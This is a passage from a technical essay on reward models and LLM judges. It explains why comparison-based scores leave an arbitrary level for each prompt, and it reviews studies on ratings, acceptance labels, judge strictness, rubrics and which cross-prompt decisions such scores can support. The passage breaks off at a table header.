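Sun and colleagues proposed cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, to get more accurate labels. They assume that labellers make fewer mistakes when the true scores are further apart. Scores usually differ more between responses to different prompts than between responses to the same prompt, because the prompts' average scores differ as well. They prove that labels for randomly chosen cross-prompt pairs are, on average, at least as accurate as labels for same-prompt pairs, provided the scores for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same general shape.

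For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' averages also have a standard deviation of 1. With Bradley–Terry noise, labellers choose the truly better response 72.5% of the time within prompts and 77.8% of the time across prompts. (The paper gives 67.5% for the within-prompt case, apparently because it uses the variance of one score instead of the variance of the difference between two.)

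More accurate labels aren't always more informative. If the responses to B were truly worth 20.5 and 19, labellers comparing them with the responses to A would almost always correctly choose B's response, so their choices would give almost no information about which response to B is better.

Sun and colleagues therefore also tested the idea experimentally. Six language models, three of them fine-tuned versions of the other three, wrote responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model labelled the preferred responses, with simulated errors. The researchers trained new reward models on 40,000 pairs of responses, drawn either from the same prompt or from the whole dataset. For each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, each new model selected the response it scored highest out of 500. The labelling model gave higher scores to the responses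 selected by models trained on cross-prompt pairs.

Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt responses were similar in score. When the researchers built same-prompt pairs from the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, the resulting reward models often failed to improve on the language model's ordinary responses, and cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. When they used the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt pairs helped much less. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had about the same average score difference as the middle-ranked pairs, so cross-prompt labels might help with ordinary datasets too.

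The published version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and these results fit that goal. But the experiment doesn't show whether the learned levels are meaningful, because prompt constants can't affect a choice among 500 responses to one prompt. The labels also came from a reward model with prompt constants of its own. If that model learned from same-prompt comparisons, its cross-prompt labels would reflect whatever constants it happened to have.

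Cross-prompt pairs don't necessarily link the responses either. If each response appears in only one comparison, 40,000 comparisons leave 40,000 separate pairs, each with its own free constant, whether or not the pairs cross prompts. Any links must then come from features the responses share. In the linear reward model described earlier, same-prompt pairs never changed the weight of a prompt-only feature, such as whether the prompt asks for code. Labels on cross-prompt pairs can determine this weight, because one prompt may ask for code when the other doesn't. The score levels then reflect what labellers said, but only as far as the features capture the differences between prompts.

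### What the rater is comparing

The question "Which response is better?" is less clear when the two responses answer different prompts. A rater might consider how useful each response is to the person who asked, how close it comes to the best possible answer, or how likely it is to be acceptable. The table gives made-up values for three responses.

| Response | Usefulness | Best possible | Lowest acceptable | Usefulness minus best possible | Usefulness minus lowest acceptable |
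|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name of a capital city | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Poem for a birthday card | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Draft of a legal letter | 6 | 9 | 5 | −3 | 1 |

The letter is the most useful, the capital city is closest to the best possible answer, and the poem exceeds its threshold by the most. Each criterion is usefulness minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so choosing a criterion means choosing these constants. All three criteria rank the responses to any one prompt in the same order, so we can't tell from same-prompt comparisons which one a labeller is using.

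The right criterion depends on what the developer wants to know. Closeness to the best possible answer shows where responses could improve, while acceptability shows which users are likely to be dissatisfied. On their web page, Sun and colleagues suggest asking which response is more helpful, and acknowledge that some prompts are easier to answer helpfully than others. Labellers would still have to decide whether to judge responses to hard prompts more leniently. If half judge by usefulness and half by closeness to the best possible answer, the letter and the capital city could each win half the votes. The fitted gap would then be zero, although no labeller thinks the two responses are equally good.

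### Ratings and the missing constant

Ratings don't require anyone to compare a letter with a capital city. Suppose raters give the responses to one prompt ratings s_i, a reward model gives them scores r_i, and the averages are s̄ and r̄. The model's average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (r_i − s_i)² = average of [(r_i − r̄) − (s_i − s̄)]² + (r̄ − s̄)².

This follows from writing each error as [(r_i − r̄) − (s_i − s̄)] + (r̄ − s̄) and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero.

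For each prompt, the average squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. Adding c(x) to all the scores changes only the second part, which is zero only when the average score equals the average rating. If the ratings are 4 and 2 and the scores are 5 and 4, the average squared error is 2.5, of which 0.25 is variance and 2.25 comes from the difference between the averages. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores removes the second part, and any other shift would leave some of it, so minimizing squared error determines the prompt constant.

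If each prompt has only one rated response, the first part is always zero. The data then determine the prompt's level but contain no direct information about which of two responses to it is better. The reverse is true of pairs. With single ratings, the network has to learn the within-prompt gaps by generalizing from other prompts.

Absolute ratings are comparable across prompts only if raters apply the same standard to every prompt. A rater might give 4 out of 5 to a partial solution of a very hard problem, because they didn't expect a complete one, and also to a summary with one small omission. If raters subtract what they expect for a prompt, b(x), from a response's usefulness, u(x, y), the ratings determine only the difference u(x, y) − b(x). More ratings would make the estimate of this difference more precise but would not separate its two terms. The ratings therefore fix the constant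 that preferences between responses to the same prompt leave arbitrary, but that constant includes the raters' expectations.

Rater strictness can have a similar effect. If the same people rate all the responses to a prompt, a strict rater who takes half a point off every score shifts the prompt's level without changing the gaps between its responses. When strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between raters, averaging the scores of four raters leaves an error of about 0.25 points in the level. Assigning raters to prompts at random keeps this error from systematically favoring any kind of prompt.

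### Do ratings rank responses as well as pairs do?

A fixed level might not be worth having if ratings led to much worse rankings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings and preferences on the same prompts and responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and indicated how much better it was.

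The strength and direction of annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Pairwise comparisons can therefore capture differences too small for a five-point scale.

The researchers used these data to train reward models from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench. One of the losses weights each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

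| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Pairs, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Pairs, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted pairs | 93.7% |

On RewardBench, ratings were about as good as pairs for ranking responses. Training on ratings and then pairs was slightly better, but it loses some of the benefit of ratings. Once training switches to pairs, the loss no longer contains the term (r̄ − s̄)², so nothing in the loss keeps the reward levels at the values learned from the ratings. RewardBench would not show a drift in these levels because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

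Showing annotators both responses may also have affected the ratings. A mediocre response can look better next to a terrible one, so its rating may be partly a comparison. Researchers could test this by showing the same response to some annotators next to a weak alternative and to others next to a strong one.

### Adding coarse quality labels to pairs

Detailed ratings for every response may be unnecessary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds coarse labels to preference data and proposes an ordinal reward model, which predicts a probability for each score from 1 to 9. A language model is instructed to grade a response, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 are used as the score probabilities. The final score is the average of the nine scores, weighted by their probabilities.

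Training on pairs raises the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. This doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, even though the scale has fixed ends. The probability is 1 whether the model puts all its weight on 9 for the chosen response and 8 for the rejected one, or on 2 and 1.

The researchers therefore labelled responses as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to score good responses between 7 and 9, normal ones between 4 and 6, and bad ones between 1 and 3. A pair of bad responses can then score 3 and 1, but not 9 and 8. The labels don't determine where in its range a response belongs, so if good answers to two prompts score 7 and 9, we can't conclude that the second is better.

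To test the levels, experts picked 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on pairs already scored most of the good ones above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5, possibly because it had learned to associate high grades with good responses during its original training as a language model. Adding the labels moved the scores towards 7 to 9 for good responses and 1 to 3 for bad ones, and cut the calibration error for the three bands from 10.6% to 5.2%. Average accuracy on four ranking benchmarks hardly changed (74.2% without the labels and 73.9% with them).

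This is better evidence of meaningful levels than a ranking benchmark could provide, but the 200 responses were easy cases, so they don't show whether a fairly good answer to a hard prompt gets the same score as a fairly good answer to an easy one. For general prompts, an AI system produced the labels and people made simple corrections, so the bands partly reflect that system's standards.

### Accepting or rejecting a response

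The simplest absolute judgment is whether a response is good enough. Suppose people accept a response with probability

P(accept) = σ(r(x, y) − τ),

where τ is a threshold. The log odds of acceptance are then r(x, y) − τ. If the threshold is the same for every prompt, acceptance rates determine all the scores up to one constant, and setting τ = 0 removes that constant too. A score of zero then means that people accept the response half the time. In the example, people would accept the responses to A 88% and 73% of the time, and the responses to B 62% and 27% of the time. Someone who knew only these rates could recover the scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.

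Now suppose the threshold depends on the prompt, as τ(x). The log odds of acceptance are then r(x, y) − τ(x). Adding any c(x) to both the scores and the threshold leaves the log odds unchanged, so the quality scores are again ambiguous by an arbitrary amount for each prompt. For example, if people expect more from responses to B, perhaps because it asks about a medical problem, the true scores might be 4.5 and 3 with a threshold of 4, and the acceptance rates would still be 62% and 27%.

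This ambiguity matters if the developer wants to know which responses are more useful, but not if the developer only wants to know which responses people will accept, because the data determine r(x, y) − τ(x). The scale can also vary by prompt. If raters judge one kind of prompt less precisely, the log odds become k(x) · [r(x, y) − τ(x)]. Zero still means that the response is at the threshold, but 1 no longer corresponds to a fixed distance above it.

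Economists face the same problem when they use purchases to infer how much people value products. Shoppers can also buy nothing, and economists usually assign this "outside option" a value of zero. Suppose two brands of coffee each sell to 40% of the people in a town, and the other 20% buy neither. In the standard logit model, each brand has a value of log(40/20) = 0.69. In another town, where many employers provide free coffee, each brand sells to 20% and the other 60% buy neither, so each brand has a value of log(20/60) = −1.10. People may like the coffee just as much in both towns, but the outside option is better in the second. Without data on the people who buy neither brand, an economist would see an even split between the brands in both towns and couldn't detect any difference in level.

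A developer can give labellers an outside option by letting them reject both responses. If this option has a score of zero and choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, labellers would choose the better response to A 67% of the time, the other response 24% of the time and neither 9% of the time. For B, the shares would be 55%, 12% and 33%. The larger share for "neither" shows that the responses to B are worse relative to the outside option. If the developer discards the "neither" answers, the better response wins 73.1% of the remaining choices for A and 81.8% for B, as in ordinary pairwise data.

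HelpSteer2-Preference included a similar option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that choosing the better response would be pointless. Wang and colleagues excluded these answers from their training data. This is reasonable for learning which response is better, but it discards information about how good the responses are in absolute terms.

Some labels record comparisons even though they look like acceptance labels. Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers that treat every winning response as positive and every losing one as negative, without using the pairing. These classifiers handled noisy labels better than Bradley–Terry models, which did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A classifier's score is the log odds of winning a comparison. With same-prompt pairs, half of each prompt's labels are positive however good or bad its responses are. In the example,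 an ideal classifier would give the responses to prompt A scores of 1 and −1, and those to prompt B scores of 1.5 and −1.5. Both prompts average zero, so the labels contain no information about which prompt has better responses.

### Learning from satisfied and dissatisfied users

People who use chat assistants often accept or reject responses, but rarely by pressing a button. For WildReward, Peng and colleagues inferred satisfaction from users' next messages in a large collection of real conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. They had a language model sort messages into five levels of satisfaction, added some less obvious signs of approval, and dropped the neutral cases. This left about 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

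They trained the reward model with ordinal regression. For each response, the model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, which is the expected label. Training assumes only that the labels are ordered, but taking the expected label treats the steps between them as equal. As with ratings, scores are comparable across prompts only if each label means the same thing for every prompt.

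This assumption can fail when a model refuses a request. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions will probably complain about a correct refusal, because no safe response could meet that person's threshold. Peng and colleagues looked for such cases and corrected about 572 of the 186,000 labels. In test cases where refusing was right, the correction raised the share in which a 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward preferred the refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on harmless prompts, where it should prefer a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

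Most prompts in these data have only one labelled response, but the model still learned to rank responses to the same prompt fairly well. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below most of the pair-trained models in the comparison. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, it scored 69.7%, while the best of the pair-trained models scored 62.8%.

Peng and colleagues also tested directly whether scores were comparable across queries. They took 948 responses from conversations not used for training and labelled each one positive or negative. They then measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive response scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two responses usually answer different queries, so prompt constants can change the AUC. WildReward had a clearly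 higher AUC than the reward models trained on pairs.

The test supports the claim that WildReward's scores predict user satisfaction across queries, but it favored WildReward in some ways. The test labels came from much the same process as WildReward's training labels, which the other models were not trained on. Two of the researchers also checked the negative cases and removed those that seemed to reflect personal preference rather than a poor response. Removing them makes the labels a better measure of quality but excludes some cases where users' thresholds differ.

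A model can even get a high AUC without judging the responses. Suppose half the queries are about code and half are casual chat, and users are dissatisfied with 80% of the code responses and 20% of the chat responses. A model that scores every chat response 1 and every code response 0 would have an AUC of 0.80, but it would give any two responses to the same query the same score. Comparing WildReward with a model that sees only the query would show how much of WildReward's advantage comes from recognizing which queries tend to leave users dissatisfied.

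## Do LLM judges and automatic checkers give absolute scores?

Developers can score responses without ratings or a trained reward model by asking an LLM judge to grade each one from 0 to 100. The Bradley–Terry ambiguity doesn't affect these grades because they aren't inferred from comparisons. If the judge gives 80 to a soup recipe and 65 to a proof, adding 10 to every grade for the soup prompt would contradict the data.

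But the same grade can mean different things for different prompts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models grading in two steps. The judge forms an internal value from the response's quality plus some noise, then outputs the highest grade whose threshold that value reaches. Each wording of the instructions has its own thresholds. Ignoring noise, if a grade of 4 requires a quality of 6 under one wording and 7 under another, a response of quality 6.5 gets a 4 under the first and a 3 under the second. Thresholds could differ between tasks in the same way. An instruction to "rate the quality from 0 to 100" doesn't define what makes a recipe or a proof worth 70, so the judge has to supply the standard.

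### How much judges' standards vary

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because subtracting 100 points from all of a judge's grades leaves the correlation unchanged.

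Standards also change when a developer updates the judge. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average grade by 133 points on the same essays. Rewording the rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from lenient to strict in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89), but changed the order considerably in a second test with English essays (0.56).

The study also gives some evidence that a judge's standard varies little from prompt to prompt. Differences in strictness between judges had a standard deviation of about 64 points, while the part that changed with the essay topic had a standard deviation of only about 16. However, all eight topics called for the same kind of essay and used the same rubric. The 16-point figure also covers only differences between judges, so if all 12 were too harsh on one topic, this would be counted as a difference between topics.

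Some judges use little of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had language models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two judges spread their grades widely, but two others mostly gave grades near 10. Changing the grading instructions changed the scale of the first two judges' scores but hardly changed the order of the solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9. Offering more grades doesn't necessarily help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that human and model grades agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10.

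### Agreement across prompts and within them

A judge can agree fairly well with reference labels overall and still be poor at choosing among responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat assistants. Each prompt had three responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama. GPT-5 graded each response from 0 to 100, and each also had a reference label between 0 and 1.

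The grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels. But when Landesberg used them to pick the best of four responses, this method achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. The paper calls this percentage recovery. For example, if random choice gave an average label of 0.70 and perfect choice gave 0.80, choosing by grade would give 0.721. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

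To explain the difference, Landesberg splits each grade and each label into the average for its prompt and a residual, or centered score. Best-of-four depends only on the residuals. Differences between prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the grades and 81% in the labels. The correlation between the two sets of residuals was only 0.27.

Residuals sum to zero for each prompt, so the overall correlation is a weighted sum of two correlations:

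r = √(0.74 · 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 · 0.19) · r_within.

With r_within = 0.27, the second term is only 0.06, so agreement on prompt averages must account for the other 0.41. The overall correlation would have risen only to 0.63 if the judge's residuals had matched the labels' perfectly, and fallen only to 0.41 if they had been unrelated, so it provides little information about how well the judge chooses between responses to one prompt.

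The variance shares probably overstate the differences between prompts. Averaging four responses per prompt leaves a quarter of their random variance, so even if all prompts were alike, about 25% of the variance would appear to lie between them. If the published shares were computed directly from such averages, correcting for this lowers them to about 65% for the grades and 75% for the labels.

It is also unclear whose judgment the labels represent. Landesberg takes them from an earlier evaluation project and calls them proxies for true quality. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a dataset with nearly the same design and reference labels from GPT-5. The labels in the later study therefore probably came from a language model too, possibly the same version of GPT-5 that served as the judge. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but 0.47 may measure how well one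 model agrees with itself under different instructions rather than how well it agrees with people.

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
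| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. Claude Sonnet 4 had a slightly higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower within-prompt correlation, so the overall figure can even put two judges in the wrong order for this purpose. (Claude's recovery was still slightly higher, so the within-prompt correlation isn't a perfect guide either.)

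The choice of responses also affects the results. Each prompt in the main dataset had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response. Including these responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart.

Agreement on prompt averages can still help a developer find subjects that an assistant handles badly, or decide where a more expensive check is worthwhile. In Landesberg's data, when the top grades were tied, replacing the judge's choice with the best response would have gained 0.124 on prompts with an average grade below 70, but only 0.052 on those with an average above 90. But the average grade poorly predicts the gain on any single prompt. Even together with the margin between the top two grades, it explained just 2.8% of the variance in the gain. Pooled selection also uses prompt averages,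 but it requires them to be comparable across very different prompts, which a correlation with labels doesn't guarantee.

### Grades or comparisons?

Part of the trouble with best-of-four was that the judge often gave several responses the same grade. It tied 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 16% for the labels. These ties arose more from the judge grading similar responses alike than from the small number of values it used. Landesberg attributes them to the number of values, which was about 20 of the 101 available, but if the judge had used 20 values equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied. A simulation in the paper also suggests that the number of values mattered less, since limiting scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

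Asking the judge to compare two responses directly avoids most ties. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, the judge's grades tied in 59.8% of pairs, and choosing by grade achieved 21.1% of the possible best-of-two gain. When the same model compared the responses directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs and achieved 61.2% of the gain. It also chose correctly in 78.5% of the pairs where the grades had tied but the labels differed, so it could detect many differences that its grades didn't show.

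Comparisons lost this advantage in two small best-of-four tests, where the judge compared all six pairs of responses to each prompt. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the possible gain with comparisons and 26.2% with grades. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with grades. GPT-5's grades recovered only 21.0% in the main test, so the results seem to depend heavily on the sample or the labels. A developer would have to test both methods on the actual task.

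Like a human labeller's comparisons, an LLM judge's comparisons leave the prompt constant undetermined. Grading all the responses to a prompt together has a similar drawback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *AffectOmni* to avoid clusters of equal scores during training, and they instruct the judge to give relative scores from 1 to 10. The same response might then get 9 in a weak group and 5 in a strong one. Relative scores suit GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway, but you can't tell from them whether the whole group is good.

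Another option is to train a judge to give both grades and rankings. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for several Indian languages that reasons about two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. It was right 90.8% of the time on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with about nine times as many parameters. But RM-Bench doesn't test whether the helpfulness scores are at the right level. A language model supplied the preference labels for training, and the researchers have not checked the judge against human preferences in these languages.

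### Calibrating grades against human scores

Developers can correct a judge's overall strictness by having people score a sample of the same responses. Sunkavalli calculated how much each judge's grades differed from human scores on average, subtracted that difference from the judge's grades, and tested the corrected grades on other essays. Most of the error remained. The typical error (the root mean square) fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, and only to 160 with 100.

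The correction mattered more for decisions that depend on a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from one of the stricter judges. Calibrating that judge with 100 essays reduced this share to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that should have failed, so it was still wrong about roughly one essay in four. Subtracting an offset can't correct disagreements about individual essays, and the right offset may depend on an essay's quality. In two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and in another set they were harsher on weak ones.

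Landesberg and Narayan use a more flexible correction. They fit a non-decreasing curve that converts grades into expected labels, using a small labelled sample. They recommend also accounting for response length, since judges often favor longer answers. For each policy, they then use a few more labels to test whether the average error is zero. A curve fitted to one policy's responses worked for three similar policies but overestimated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

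With labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time. Confidence intervals based on raw grades never contained the true average in 50 trials, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Because GPT-5 provided the labels, the experiment shows that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive one's average verdict, but it does not show that either matches human judgment.

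A policy's average grade can be accurate even when the grades for individual responses are not, because errors on different prompts can cancel. That doesn't help when choosing between responses to one prompt. Calibrating the grades with a curve that rises with the grade doesn't help either, because it can't reverse the order of two responses. When Landesberg calibrated five judges this way, their overall correlations rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

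A single curve can't correct differences between prompts, and neither can the formula used to calibrate WildReward's gaps. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating their test for each group of users or type of task. If the human labels use one standard throughout, this would show whether a grade means the same thing for code as for poems, and a developer could then fit a separate curve for each.

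### Rubrics

A developer can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, instead of asking for an overall grade. The points then have a stated meaning, such as "names the correct drug" or "recommends seeing a doctor". But the total also depends on which criteria and point values the rubric's writer chose.

Suppose one response meets two of a prompt's four criteria and another meets three, so they score 50% and 75%. Adding a fifth criterion that both meet raises the scores to 60% and 80% and shrinks the gap from 25 points to 20, even though the responses haven't changed. The new criterion multiplies each score by 0.8 and adds 20 points, so it changes both the prompt scale and the prompt constant. Other edits can change the order. If one response is correct but unclear and the other is clear but wrong, they tie on a rubric with one point for each quality. Splitting "clear"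 into "well organized" and "easy to read" makes the wrong response win by two points to one.

A score of 80% on one prompt and 60% on another doesn't show which response is better unless the two rubrics are equally demanding. Using the same rubric for both prompts removes differences in the criteria, but the scores still depend on what the judge counts as "well organized" in a recipe and in a proof.

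*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares rubric judges with human raters on material from seven benchmarks, including essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. The judges were three language models and two "decision models", which output a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On criteria with several levels, such as a rating from 1 to 5, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels in all seven test sets. In six of the seven, all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did.

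The difference was largest for essays by English learners. The language models matched the human label exactly 14% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched their colleagues 51% of the time. One of the decision models, Perplexity's Decider, reached 47% to 51% with the same criteria, so the wording alone doesn't explain why the other judges were strict. The raters used each benchmark's original instructions, whereas the judges used criteria that the researchers had rewritten, so part of the gap may come from conventions that the new criteria left out.

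Using several judges may not correct a shared bias. When Jev, the other decision model, was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, versus the 50% expected if their errors were independent. If three judges all score a response 2 out of 5, that is weak evidence that people would do the same.

### Unit tests and other checkers

Automatic checkers leave less room for interpretation. A unit test runs a program and compares its output with the correct result, and a mathematics checker compares a final answer with a known solution. A pass means the same thing whenever the same tests run, although a program can pass incomplete tests and still contain an error. The score is coarse, since a clear solution and a barely readable one both get 1 if they pass.

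Pass rates are harder to compare across prompts because they depend on both the policy and the problem. If a policy passes 90% of the time on one problem and 10% on another, the second problem is harder for that policy, but its attempts there aren't necessarily poor by other standards, since another policy might pass only 1% of the time. Running several policies on the same problems helps show whether a low pass rate comes from a weak policy or a hard problem.

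The split into prompt averages and residuals works for checkers too, with the pass rate as the prompt average. If half the problems have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%, the variance between prompts is 0.16 out of a total of 0.25, or 64%. If every problem had a pass rate of 50%, the between-prompt share would be zero. Landesberg examined 512 mathematics problems with 32 solutions each and found that only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems. An LLM judge's overall correlation with correctness was 0.38, not far above its within-prompt correlation of 0.30. Agreement on prompt averages can't raise the overall correlation as much when most of the variance lies within prompts.

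A checker can tell a group of all-correct solutions from a group of all-wrong ones, but GRPO learns nothing from either because the scores within each group are identical. Raj and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 70% judge-scored and 30% checker-scored prompts, and had to discard 35% to 49% of the checker groups for this reason. All the judge groups had differences to learn from, so the mixture that reached the model was roughly 80% judge-scored and 20% checker-scored.

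## Which decisions across prompts can rest on reward scores?

A reward model's scores, unlike an automatic checker's results, include an unknown constant c(x) for each prompt x and perhaps an unknown scale a(x), but some decisions do not depend on either.

| Use of the scores | Does c(x) affect it? | Does a(x) affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n for one prompt | No | No |
| Average difference between two models on the same prompts | No | Yes |
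| Average scores on different sets of prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Reward curve during training | Only if the prompts change | Yes |
| Fixed acceptance threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled selection | Yes | Yes |
| Dividing a sampling budget among prompts | Depends on the rule | Yes |

### Comparing two language models

Suppose language models A and B answer the same n prompts, and a developer averages the difference between their scores. If we add c(x_i) to every score for prompt x_i, the average difference is

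(1/n) · Σ_i [r(x_i, y_i^A) + c(x_i) − r(x_i, y_i^B) − c(x_i)] = (1/n) · Σ_i [r(x_i, y_i^A) − r(x_i, y_i^B)].

Each constant is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. It also cancels when each model writes several responses per prompt and the developer first averages each model's scores for that prompt, because both averages rise by c(x_i).

The proof requires each prompt to have the same weight for both models. Suppose A fails to answer 10 of 100 prompts, and the developer averages A's scores over the other 90 and B's over all 100. If the constant is −5 for those ten prompts and 0 for the rest, it lowers B's average by 0.5 and leaves A's unchanged. Dropping the ten prompts for both models would avoid this.

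The prompt scale doesn't cancel when one model's scores are subtracted from another's. If model A scores 1 point higher than model B on one prompt and 0.8 points lower on another, A leads by 0.1 on average. If the scores on those prompts are multiplied by 0.5 and 2, the differences become 0.5 and −1.6, and B leads by 0.55. Counting the prompts on which each model wins avoids this problem, but it ignores the size of the differences.

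When the two models answer different prompts, the difference between their average scores includes the difference between the two prompt sets' average constants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found signs that this matters in practice when they split 356 HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length and compared the average scores of the responses in each half. All 17 reward models and LLM judges gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, which could be chance. A developer who tested one model mostly on long prompts would probably underrate it.

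They also simulated a leaderboard in which each of five language models answered only one of four sets of prompts. They repeated this 20 times with different assignments. The ranking differed from the one on all the prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 runs, depending on the reward model. Centering didn't clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a 70-billion-parameter judge. Giving every model the same prompts is more reliable than centering.

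A reward curve, which plots the average score of each training batch, has the same weakness. Suppose the prompt constants have a standard deviation of 2 and each batch contains 64 new prompts. The difference between two batch averages then has a standard deviation of 0.35 from the constants alone, which is enough to hide a real improvement of 0.1. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise but doesn't correct for a change in the mix of prompts. If training moves from casual chat to mathematics, and the reward model scores mathematics 3 points lower, the curve will fall even while the policy improves. Scoring every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts avoids both problems.

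### Dividing a sampling budget

A developer with a fixed number of responses to generate may want more for some prompts than for others. One rule is to add each new response where it is expected to raise the best score most. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the expected best score is 0.56s above the mean with two responses, 0.85s with three and 1.03s with four. c(x) shifts the mean and the best score equally, so it doesn't change the expected gain from another response, but a(x) multiplies that gain.

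In the earlier example, the arithmetic question has a prompt scale of 2 and the essay has a prompt scale of 0.5. If the true scores for both have a standard deviation of 1, the best split of eight responses is four each. But the fitted scores have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so the rule assigns six responses to the arithmetic question and two to the essay.

Another rule gives more responses to prompts with low average scores, on the theory that responses to those prompts need the most improvement. This rule also depends on c(x), so it may give extra responses to prompts whose scores are low only because c(x) is low.

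### Do the levels help in pooled selection?

Comparisons don't determine the level of the scores for each prompt, so picking the highest-scoring responses across all prompts could in principle do no better than chance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well this kind of selection works with real reward models. Their main data came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, scored all 1,512 responses with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and kept the top 30%, or 454 responses.

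The average human rating of the kept responses was 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would average 2.83, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

The researchers then centered the scores. Two small language models each wrote six reference responses to every prompt, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these twelve responses from each candidate's score. This shifted the scores of a prompt's four candidates by the same amount, so their ranking stayed the same, but the kept set still got worse for every reward model.

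They repeated the test on two other collections. RoSE has 500 news articles with eight summaries each, and the measure is the share of key facts a summary includes. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and they generated six responses to each. The last three columns show how much centering changed the average of the kept set. The measures for RoSE and IFEval run from 0 to 1.

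| Reward model | Training data | HelpSteer, raw scores | HelpSteer, change | RoSE, change | IFEval, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
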